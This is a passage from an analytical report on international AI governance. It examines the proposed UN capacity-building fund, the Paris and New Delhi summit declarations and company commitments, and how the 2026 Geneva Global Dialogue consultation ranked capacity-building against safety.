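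An equal division is a reasonable approximation, because Guterres expected the package to be of similar size everywhere at first. Ethiopia, with over 100 million people, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000, would start with roughly the same amount. This might pay for everything Tuvalu could use, but it would fund only a pilot project in Ethiopia. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of a testing institute at $10 million a year, which would use up the grant in either country in one to three years.

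### How the fund would work

Guterres sorted countries into five levels of AI maturity. They determine who would be eligible and what success would mean.

| Level | Typical situation | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, nascent | No working strategy, weak internet and electricity, few experts | Public budgets, aid and philanthropy |
| 1, experimenters | First pilots in health, education or farming; regulation patchy | The same |
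| 2, ready | National data centres or clusters, some start-ups | Development banks mixed with aid and private money |
| 3, enabled | Wide use in public services and industry | A similar mix, with more private money |
| 4, developers | Trains large models | Private investors |

The fund would serve mainly countries at level 0 and try to bring a group of them to level 1, where development banks might be more willing to lend. It would also help some countries towards level 2, and would close once it had met its goals. The reasoning is sound for countries that investors avoid because the returns are too low, but the fund would do little for Kenya or India, which have more influence in these debates than the countries it is for.

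A steering committee would guide the fund's decisions. Guterres proposed including donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, among them recipients' representatives, but did not say how many seats each would have. Independent technical panels would assess the proposals. Civil society and smaller donors would have an advisory group, which should work "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The fund would publish its contributions and decisions.

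The number of seats matters because a donor on the committee could, for example, favour chips from its own companies over the auditors that a recipient asked for. Guterres used the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model. Its board includes governments that receive its grants, alongside donors, foundations and affected communities. The Global Fund ties payments to agreed results and has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002.

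That record shows that voluntary contributions can raise large sums. But the health fund can measure progress by counting patients on treatment, whereas Guterres acknowledged that funders of AI lack a shared understanding of what closes the gap.

His suggestions for raising the money are more speculative. In one, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion of those transactions at the lower rate, or $6 trillion at the higher rate. He cited as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the global health agency Unitaid since 2006. This averages roughly $130 million a year, and at that pace the AI fund would take more than 20 years to reach $3 billion.

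Another option is to sell bonds, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does through a partner, and spend the proceeds immediately. Investors buy those bonds because donor governments have made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. A government could volunteer for such an obligation, but it would be a much bigger commitment than endorsing a fund. Creditors could also cancel part of a poor country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity. That would help only countries with debts to forgive, and it could lead them to put AI ahead of clinics or schools in their budgets.

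### What governments and companies have paid

Guterres repeated the request in New Delhi in February 2026, this time with a single $3 billion target. He described this as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to a UN transcript. The comparison holds for companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon or Alphabet, but not for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are much smaller.

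Spending is a better comparison than sales because it shows how much a developer thinks its own capacity is worth. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported $52.5 billion of capital spending for 2024, the year of both resolutions, mostly on servers and data centres. At that rate, it would spend the fund's $3 billion target in three weeks. The data centres also serve search, video and cloud customers, so the figure overstates Google's spending on frontier AI. Even so, the fund would not make dozens of countries into competitors of Google, and Guterres did not suggest that it would.

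In July 2026, ten months after the deadline for his first report, Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund. Mills observed in September that the Assembly had acted on the advisory body's proposals for a panel and a dialogue but not on the fund, and doubted whether any capital would appear. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Bridgetown summit closed on 23 November with another appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more, but it reports no pledge. There seems to be no public record of anyone pledging money to the fund or paying into it by that date. Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

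Funding for AI has also been announced elsewhere. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the EU announced €200 billion of investment in AI. Guterres cautioned that several such announcements had no clear source of funds. Even if the African fund received all its money, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might get nothing from the recent announcements. At the summit that adopted the Compact, Pichai announced a $120 million Google training programme. That money would have covered 4% of the UN's target if Google had given it to a common fund.

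Governments have been readier to offer institutions than cash. Guterres invited them to nominate training and research centres for a UN-supported network on capacity-building. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 countries that had done so by the New Delhi summit in February 2026:

- **Africa:** Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa
- **Asia:** China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam
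- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil and Trinidad and Tobago
- **Europe:** Slovakia

By July the network had more than 20 members. No G7 country was among the first 14, so it began without most of the governments that usually finance development projects. Its members can still exchange courses, data and advice. Staff at a centre in Nairobi, for example, may know more about running a chatbot on cheap phones than staff at one in London.

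### The Scientific Panel's three routes

With so little money expected, it matters a great deal which part a country pays for first. The Scientific Panel's brief of 22 November 2026 is the most direct guidance governments have received on this. The Panel advised countries to choose among its three routes (using existing systems, adapting open models or building new ones) according to the problem, their resources and their national priorities.

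It also found that the effect of frontier models on whole economies remains uncertain, while narrower systems built for specific tasks have already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. This undermines a common reason for wanting a national frontier model. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from an AI governance centre at Oxford University, gives a technical reason for the same advice. The computing power needed for a given ability falls over time as methods improve, but the amount used to train the most advanced models keeps growing exponentially. Reaching the frontier therefore keeps getting more expensive, while a country willing to stay a few years behind can get the same abilities for less.

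Ukraine has taken the middle route. It chose Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, for its national language model, according to a Ukrainian contributor to a report by the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank. The contributor wrote that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer", or controlling the changes made to someone else's model. Google cannot withdraw a model that Ukraine has already downloaded, but it can decide not to publish the next one. Ukraine also inherits any faults in the original and has to test for them itself.

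According to Xinhua, the Panel judged that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of all the parts of capacity but currently attract the least investment. For example, a set of recorded conversations in Hausa could help a clinic transcribe consultations, a school build a reading aid and a regulator check a foreign chatbot, and it would still be useful when the next model came out. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time and is soon slower than newer chips.

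According to the Panel, investors neglect data because a company can sell chips or cloud services but earns little from a public data set that its competitors can use too. This is a good argument for public funding. The drawback for the country that pays is that foreign developers can also use the data, and they may be the first to make a product from it. Licences could require them to pay or to share their improvements, if the country has the lawyers to enforce the terms.

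The Panel added that a country can adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully selected local data. Xinhua reported no cost figures. The claim is plausible, since the Ugandan speech project described in the previous section needed little computing power, but collecting and checking the recordings can cost far more than the computing.

The Panel concluded that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" by choosing smaller or open models while guardrails are placed on frontier ones. At least as Xinhua summarised it, this conclusion goes too far. Countries could avoid some dependence on foreign suppliers, and perhaps some faults in systems they would otherwise have bought, but they would still be exposed to a scam or a pathogen that someone elsewhere made with a frontier model. Their protection from those harms comes from the guardrails, in which most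 of these countries have no say.

### Whether the money would buy regulation

The main objection to the fund is that it would help countries buy AI without helping them control it. Some of the UN's language gives grounds for this suspicion. Guterres called $3 billion "a small price for AI diffusion" that would also benefit the businesses building AI. His report said that neglected regions "will become new markets" and proposed that companies supply services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to those markets and to local talent. In New Delhi, he said the fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", but he did not mention regulators.

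The order of the five levels is a more serious problem. A country at level 1 is already trying out AI in hospitals and schools, but its regulation is fragmented. Laws that deal with discrimination and give people an effective remedy appear only in the description of how a country reaches level 3. The fund would take most recipients to level 1 and a few towards level 2. Even if it worked as planned, a patient could be harmed by an AI system it had helped to introduce and have no effective remedy.

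Guterres could answer that countries are adopting AI anyway. A speaker from the UN Development Programme said at a 2026 United Nations session on the AI divide that AI enters countries through government purchasing and outside vendors faster than institutions can keep up. Vendors would still bring AI into these countries without a fund. Regulators also learn from having AI to regulate, and an official who has never used a model will struggle to write rules for one.

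His report also includes regulation in the plan. Two of the five stated purposes of the minimum package are to equip "legislators, regulators and officials" to write effective laws and guidelines, and to let countries take a meaningful part in setting international standards. Training officials is also cheap compared with buying chips. The report describes a five-part German course on impact assessments, rules for buying AI, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. According to the report, more than 87% of the graduates implemented a national AI strategy within 18 months, though governments that send people on such a course have probably already decided to write a strategy.

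Having a strategy also doesn't mean enforcing it. The Scientific Panel counted more than 40 frameworks and ethical guidelines for AI worldwide and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work, as The Next Web (2026) reported. A fund that paid for another 90 could meet its targets and leave the public no better protected. Guterres proposed an annual review of changes in "AI capability and usage" and of their effects on development, but usage would rise even if a ministry installed an unsafe chatbot in every clinic. The UNIN summary of the Panel's November brief suggests a better measure. It treats the ability to evaluate and govern AI as part of capacity and warns that computing power and training numbers are an incomplete measure.

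The objection is therefore right about the fund's incentives but overstated as a case against the money. Much of what the fund would buy is useful to both vendors and regulators. The Hausa recordings can train a product or expose its faults, and a programmer can work for a vendor or for the office that inspects it. Whether the regulator benefits depends on whether it can pay that programmer enough to stay and has the legal power to demand access to a system. The fund could help with the salary, but the legal power has to come from the country's own parliament.

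Donors could still make it more likely. Guterres suggested paying some grants only when countries reach agreed milestones, as the health fund does. One milestone could be a published independent audit of an AI system the government uses. The unreleased audit of the Latin American child-welfare model suggests that some governments would find publishing an audit harder than opening a data centre.

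## Paris and New Delhi: the summits turn from safety to access

Soon after the UN took up capacity-building, the invitation-only summits did too. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 15 references to "AI safety" in the main declaration from Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The trend is clear, although the count doesn't adjust for the length of each text and governments can discuss dangers without using the phrase.

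### Paris widens the subject

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. The hosts kept the risks of advanced AI on the programme but added jobs, the environment, market concentration and access to the technology. Fifty-eight countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did the EU and the African Union Commission.

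The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said it was unclear about global governance and did too little to address AI's effects on national security. The American position has to be inferred from a speech by Vice President JD Vance, who warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Stronger language on governance might have satisfied Britain but would have made an American signature even less likely.

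The Paris summit produced some money for capacity-building. France announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a foundation that supports public data sets and open-source tools. Governments including India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria backed it. The endowment is about an eighth of what the UN wants for its fund. MLex (2025) reported that ten countries, again including India and Nigeria, endorsed a charter in favour of open models and standards.

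People who wanted a summit on frontier safety were disappointed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity".

### How India framed the New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first in the series to take place in the Global South, and by far the largest, with about 600,000 people attending in person. Much of the site was a trade exhibition. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports that about 118 countries took part. (The match with the UN advisory body's figure for excluded countries is a coincidence.)

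The Indian government organised the summit around three principles, or sutras: people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, or chakras, turned these into subjects for discussion. More than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government background paper. India consulted much more widely than Britain had in 2023. But the groups worked on themes that suited India, which has a large software industry, many languages and a government eager to attract data centres.

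Singh and colleagues describe the change as a move from building models to deploying them. The earlier summits mainly discussed how a few developers should control their most capable systems. India wanted to discuss how farmers, patients and students could benefit from existing systems.

### The seven pillars

The declaration has a short section on each working group's subject, in which the signatories support a general aim and then mention one or two related projects.

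| Pillar | What the signatories recognise | Linked projects |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | All countries need affordable access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption can drive development | Global AI Impact Commons, a library of AI applications |
| Secure and trusted AI | Public trust depends on secure and robust systems | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks |
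| Science | Researchers need better access to AI infrastructure | Network of AI-for-science institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI can widen access to knowledge and services | Platform for exchanging lessons |
| Human capital | Workers, officials and the public need AI skills | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI uses more and more energy and natural resources | Efficiency principles and an infrastructure playbook |

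The New Delhi declaration is almost entirely about access, but its language is weaker than the language governments used for frontier safety in 2023. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the signatories "take note of" most of the declaration's projects and "recognize" the others. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments "resolved" to cooperate on frontier risk and "welcomed" efforts to build capacity. The New Delhi declaration also has no budget or deadlines, and it never mentions developing countries or the Global South.

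The Global AI Impact Commons is one of the more practical results. It describes AI projects in a standard format covering their outcomes, partners, and technical, financial and staffing needs, so that other countries can judge whether to copy them. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. The tool needs modest resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition, and pilots have begun in Africa.

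But the Commons is a collection of successes, so an official could read every entry and learn nothing about cases like the Latin American child-welfare model. Singh and colleagues, whose institution helped to create the Commons, suggest adding projects that failed or harmed people. They also want permanent funding and staff to check entries, because the collection would soon become unreliable if neglected.

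India's own rules also fall short of the environmental pillar. At the summit, two Indian conglomerates promised to invest in AI infrastructure, Reliance $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Most of the country's data centres are in its most water-stressed cities, and the centres' water consumption could rise from an estimated 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. Yet a developer can build a data centre without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and the official efficiency guidelines carry no penalties. India endorsed voluntary principles on efficient AI at the summit but did not require new data centres to follow them.

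### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

"Diffusion" here means spreading the ability to use and build AI. The charter aims to promote access to foundational AI resources, support innovation that meets local needs, and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems. Singh and colleagues list computing power, data sets and open-source models among the foundational resources.

Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, who work on the Indian government's AI programme, argued in an opinion article that developing countries need wider access to computing power and data to go from being "AI takers" to "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026). They wrote that high-income countries host 86% of the world's top high-performance computing systems, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity.

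India's own programme shows what such access could involve. The government offers researchers and companies more than 38,000 GPUs at under 100 rupees an hour each, compared with over 200 rupees elsewhere. A university that used 100 of them continuously for 30 days would pay at most 7.2 million rupees, or roughly $80,000, and save at least that much. The programme also has a public library of more than 7,400 data sets.

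The declaration calls the charter a "voluntary and non-binding framework" that respects national laws, so none of its provisions obliges a government or company to share anything. For example, the charter does not give a researcher in Zambia the right to use India's subsidised chips.

Support for the charter was also narrower than the headlines suggested. All the signatories of the declaration took note of it, but only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it. A government that only took note of the charter acknowledged it without agreeing to act on it.

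### What the text leaves out

The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. The closest passage is the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", which begins, "Advancing secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust". The signatories say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without specifying those aspects. They also support technical solutions, voluntary measures led by industry, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

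The declaration omits all the main terms of the frontier agenda, including "frontier", "risk", "misuse" and "testing". It also omits the terms that critics of that agenda had wanted governments to use, such as "bias", "privacy", "accountability" and "human rights". It does not mention any harm that AI has caused. Some press coverage overstated the declaration's attention to safety. The Statesman, for instance, listed safety among the declaration's points of emphasis.

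The wording was largely settled before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February. It already had all seven sections, including "Secure and Trusted AI", and later changes mostly corrected grammar. On 8 February, the Indian government's background paper had still called the corresponding working group "Safe and Trusted AI".

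It is unclear from the published draft who proposed "secure" for the new heading. India did not object to the word "safety" in general, since it was setting up an IndiaAI Safety Institute at the time. The British or American government might have preferred "secure", since both had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and Britain's had become the AI Security Institute.

### From 88 endorsements to 92

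Reports of the summit give different totals for endorsements, mostly because countries kept joining after it ended. The Indian government announced 88 endorsements on 21 February. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted these as 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

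IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had since joined. A list from the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026) has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Colombia brought the total to 92.

| Stage | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 |
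| Embassy list, with Bangladesh | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| 24 February, with Costa Rica and Guatemala | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| Foreign ministry's list, with Colombia | 90 | 2 | 92 |

Two other figures come from counting the organisations differently. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, and adding IFAD brings this to the total of 91. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

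The final list is far broader than the one from Bletchley Park. It includes 12 African countries, up from three, as well as Cuba, Trinidad and Tobago, and Fiji. No Caribbean or Pacific island state took part in 2023. But 42 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group are missing, including Nigeria, which signed at both Bletchley Park and Paris, and South Africa, which signed in Paris.

### Why the United States and China both signed

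On 20 February the White House official Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). By the following evening the United States had endorsed the summit's declaration. The endorsement was consistent with Kratsios's statement because the declaration contains no global governance. Its signatories promise to respect national sovereignty, and the text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "governance".

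China's endorsement is less surprising, since it had also signed at Bletchley Park and Paris. It had almost no delegates in New Delhi, where the summit coincided with Chinese New Year, but the subject suited its government, which had led the UN's resolution on capacity-building.

Countries also understood access to AI in different ways. Indian officials wanted developing countries to build their own AI. Kratsios told them that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", and offered to sell them American AI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued that governments and hospitals needed control of the "turn-on and turn-off button". The declaration's signatories hoped to help all countries "develop, adopt and deploy" AI, which fits all three interpretations.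 They also favoured open-source applications "and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", which covers both free Chinese models and paid American ones.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. Britain had rejected the Paris statement partly because the statement was unclear about global governance, yet the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention global governance at all. Its passage on security may have helped, although it doesn't cover national security specifically. Signing was also less awkward because the United States signed too.

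Singh and colleagues see the long list of endorsements as proof that a country in the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. India did choose the subject, and it persuaded two governments that had refused to sign in Paris. But a host can get almost any government to sign a text that commits it to nothing. The endorsements are better evidence of India's power to set the agenda than of agreement about what to do. On the sidelines, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains, which was a more concrete choice of partner than anything in the declaration.

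### What the companies promised

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names 11 of them, none of which is Chinese. Seven (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had also signed the Seoul commitments. The other four (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket) are Indian.

The first commitment is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use the companies' systems. This should help governments understand the effects of AI on jobs, skills and productivity. A labour ministry might learn, for example, that its citizens use a chatbot mainly for customer service work, and plan its training courses accordingly. Only the developers have this information, so it would be new to governments. But the companies would presumably choose the categories, and aggregated figures do not show whether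 an answer harmed the person who received it.

The second commitment is to strengthen the testing of AI systems in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it the first of its kind, though not binding, and credit it to years of research and advocacy by language specialists.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
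|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, later 20 | 13 |
| Main concern | Severe harm from the most capable models | Economic effects and performance across languages |
| What developers should produce | A safety framework with risk thresholds | Usage data and multilingual evaluations |
| Promise to stop | Yes, if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | None reported |
| Deadline | The Paris summit | None reported |
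| Main users of the results | The public, with some confidential details for home governments | Policymakers and researchers in any country |

A company that kept the Seoul commitments might have to abandon a valuable model, which makes them much more demanding than the New Delhi commitments. Keeping the New Delhi commitments would take a developer some staff time and perhaps cause it some embarrassment. They also fit its commercial interests, because a chatbot that works well in Telugu can win more customers in India.

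Usage data and language tests are useful even to countries without AI developers of their own, as long as their governments can interpret them.

The second commitment's effect on safety depends on what the companies test. A developer could satisfy a promise to improve "evaluation" by checking its model's general knowledge in Swahili, but only testing the model's safeguards would help prevent a scam or an attack.

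Perrigo points out that the new commitments made in New Delhi did not overtly mention previous summits' work on AI risks. The Seoul signatories did not withdraw their earlier promises there, but several companies had still not published the frameworks they had promised, and the summit would have been an obvious occasion to ask why.

### Was safety dropped or redefined?

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. That is true of the declaration but less clearly true of the summit as a whole, because IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of 12 documents, includes one called "AI and Child Safety". Judging by the titles, none of the documents is about loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

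Company leaders raised the subject on stage. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and warned of a global totalitarian regime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could arrive within five years. The hall was more than half empty when they spoke because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

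Participants in New Delhi could therefore discuss frontier safety, as they could many other subjects, but the summit had no process for turning these discussions into decisions. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by the civil society group Global Partners Digital, reports that virtually every AI topic came up somewhere in the programme or the side events. Participants on the sidelines discussed limits on certain AI capabilities and uses, openness about safeguards, and common standards for reporting incidents. With so many separate discussions, the group found it hard to build a coalition around any of them. It was also uneasy about India's "visible cosiness" with companies whose investment it wanted. Bachrach and Baratz were concerned with issues that never get a public hearing, whereas most issues in New Delhi were heard but then left out of the text.

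One can argue that India redefined safety around the needs of countries that had little say at Bletchley Park. If a health chatbot might misunderstand a pregnant woman, testing it in her language is a safety measure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the summit's motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", because it made human flourishing a credible subject for an AI summit. She told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used it.

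The work around the declaration gives this reading some support. The Safe and Trusted AI working group, which had a mandate to promote transparency, accountability and shared safeguards, proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing and evaluating systems in the Global South. This proposal seems to have become the declaration's "Trusted AI Commons". The companies' promise on languages addresses a weakness in their safeguards. The Global South research network launched at the summit also defines safety broadly.

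The declaration offers little evidence of a new definition of safety that suits more countries. Such a definition would at least name the harms those countries face, such as biased credit scores, faulty welfare systems and scams in local languages, but the signatories named none of them. The declaration refers to job losses, an obvious danger for India's large technology workforce, only indirectly, as a need for new skills. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, said she was still waiting for the summit to discuss "job eliminations", along with power infrastructure and the effects on artists.

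The New Delhi declaration leaves out testing and human rights, probably because policy changed in Washington rather than because the declaration had many signatories or had to meet the needs of developing countries. The UN General Assembly has more than twice as many members as the declaration has signatories, yet its resolution of March 2024 covered both subjects, and many developing countries supported it. The United States led that resolution under President Biden. By 2026 the US government wanted a much weaker text, and India wanted it to sign.

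The declaration dropped both kinds of safety, though some of the companies and working groups redefined the term. This helped countries in the Global South only a little, because the repository was voluntary and the companies would test their own products.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that these countries could have got much more. He told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forces those two to coordinate with anyone else. This is a fair description of the other countries' bargaining position on frontier models, but it applies less to deployment, where governments decide what their ministries buy and could have agreed on common conditions for suppliers. India, with 1.4 billion potential users, was better placed than most to propose them.

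Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Singh and colleagues see little appetite for a global watchdog, but suggest that the Swiss start discussions on a scientific institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near the city. It would independently audit AI models in the settings where people use them, and developing countries could use its testing tools without building their own institutes. Such an institution could look for both dangerous capabilities and faults in how models handle local languages, if developers gave it access to their models and governments paid for it.

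## The Geneva dialogue of July 2026: governments put capacity-building first

Five months after the New Delhi summit, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the months before, the organisers asked governments, companies, campaigners and academics which of seven subjects were their priorities. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. This is probably the closest thing to a vote between the two agendas, although the organisers did not design the question as one.

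### How the Assembly and the co-chairs fixed the themes

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel together in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the Dialogue's website. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes their first version, in which the secretary-general would have appointed 20 experts to run the Panel and the Assembly would have elected a separate advisory committee of 40. The states settled on a single 40-member body.

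Development was part of the Dialogue's purpose from the start. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Assembly's aims, which include helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides, but not preventing severe harm. In a concept note for the launch, the UN (2025) also presented the Dialogue partly as a remedy for exclusion, citing the 118 countries missing from prominent AI initiatives.

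The Assembly listed safety first among the seven topics and capacity-building second. The president of the Assembly appointed two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, as co-chairs. They grouped the topics into four themes. The letters in the table show the order in the resolution.

| Theme in Geneva | Topics from the resolution | Leaders of the discussion |
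|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | (c) social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | Gabon's digital minister; a co-founder of the chatbot company Yellow.ai |
| Bridging AI divides | (b) capacity gaps; (g) open software, data and models | Trinidad and Tobago's AI minister; the head of DiploFoundation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) development of such systems; (d) compatible approaches to governance | Costa Rica's technology minister; the head of Partnership on AI |
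| Human rights | (e) protection of rights; (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight | Spain's digital minister; the founder of Lawyers Hub Africa |

The grouping moved safety from first place to third and paired it with "interoperability", making different countries' rules work together. The co-chairs had called this theme "responsible and interoperable approaches" in the UN's *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*. The UN later dropped "responsible" and used the resolution's wording, "interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Neither title mentions severe harm or frontier models. Participants in a session with this title could easily spend their time on definitions and reporting forms, which matter to a company selling in 20 countries but would not stop the release of a dangerous model.

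Developing countries mostly liked the plan. The Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries that negotiates together at the UN, commented on the themes on 8 April. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the group supported all four but complained that the draft had nothing on the proposed global fund. It also asked for discussion of jobs, the environmental damage from data centres and mining, and the effect of "unilateral coercive measures" (a term that covers sanctions), but it did not ask for more time on safety.

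The G77 also urged the co-chairs to avoid simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are small. The draft had allowed two thematic discussions to run at once, but Brookings describes the final ones as plenaries. A change like this can determine whether a two-person delegation hears the debate on safety.

The co-chairs named the eight discussion leaders on 8 June. In their letter (UN, 2026), they reported 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations. None of the four governments they chose has a leading frontier developer in its country, so the meeting's leadership was very different from that of the testing session at Bletchley Park.

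### The question behind the ranking

On the opening day, the International Telecommunication Union announced that the consultation had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals in every region (*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic and cultural implications. More than 500 respondents wanted the process to continue after July.

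Several respondents published their submissions, so the question can be reconstructed. In the copy from the OECD (2026), the UN asked which themes "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The options were the resolution's seven topics, (a) to (g) in the table above. The safety option read "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Respondents could choose up to four topics and had 300 words to explain their choice.

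The form did not ask respondents to rank the themes, so the UN presumably ranked them by how many respondents chose each. Such a ranking can exaggerate a disagreement. Suppose 80 of 100 governments choose capacity-building and 78 choose safety, while 80 of 100 campaign groups choose safety and 78 choose capacity-building. The two groups would have different top themes even though they almost agree. The real gap may be much larger than in this example, but the ITU did not give the numbers.

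The words "active engagement by your entity" may also have led respondents to choose according to what they could contribute rather than how serious they thought each problem was. The OECD explained that its selection reflected its "potential contribution" to the Dialogue's themes. A ministry that runs training courses and has never tested a model could reasonably choose capacity-building even if it considered loss of control the greater danger.

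"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" also covers much more than frontier safety, as it did in the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asked the UN to give priority to human accountability for AI and control over it, but wanted "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission, called for agreed "red lines" around uses of AI that endanger human rights and democracy. Someone with either view would have good reason to choose safety without wanting another summit on frontier safety like the one at Bletchley Park.

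Some proposals fit both leading categories. The Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, wanted regional AI audit units and testing in many languages, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. A regional audit unit builds capacity, and its purpose is safety. CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, an international digital rights coalition, wanted dedicated funding for capacity-building and mechanisms to hold governments and companies to their commitments (CCG and GNI, 2026). Respondents like these could choose both themes, and the ranking doesn't show how many did.

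The respondents also selected themselves. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, describes an open portal for written input. The people who used it had heard about the consultation and had time to answer a long questionnaire, so they do not represent the public or even their own professions.

Little information is available about who responded. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the most. The UN does not appear to have published the number of governments that replied, the percentages for each theme or a ranking by region. The ITU said that "most" other groups put safety first, which suggests that at least one did not, but it did not name the exception. If business was among the groups that put safety first, that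 would be some evidence against the suspicion that companies would rather talk about development than safety.

### Why governments answered differently

The simplest explanation is that most countries are developing countries. The UN's African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean groups have 141 of its 193 members. In its July statement, the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, used almost the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The G77 described safeguards, human oversight and accountability as essential, but added that countries need concrete support to put them into practice.

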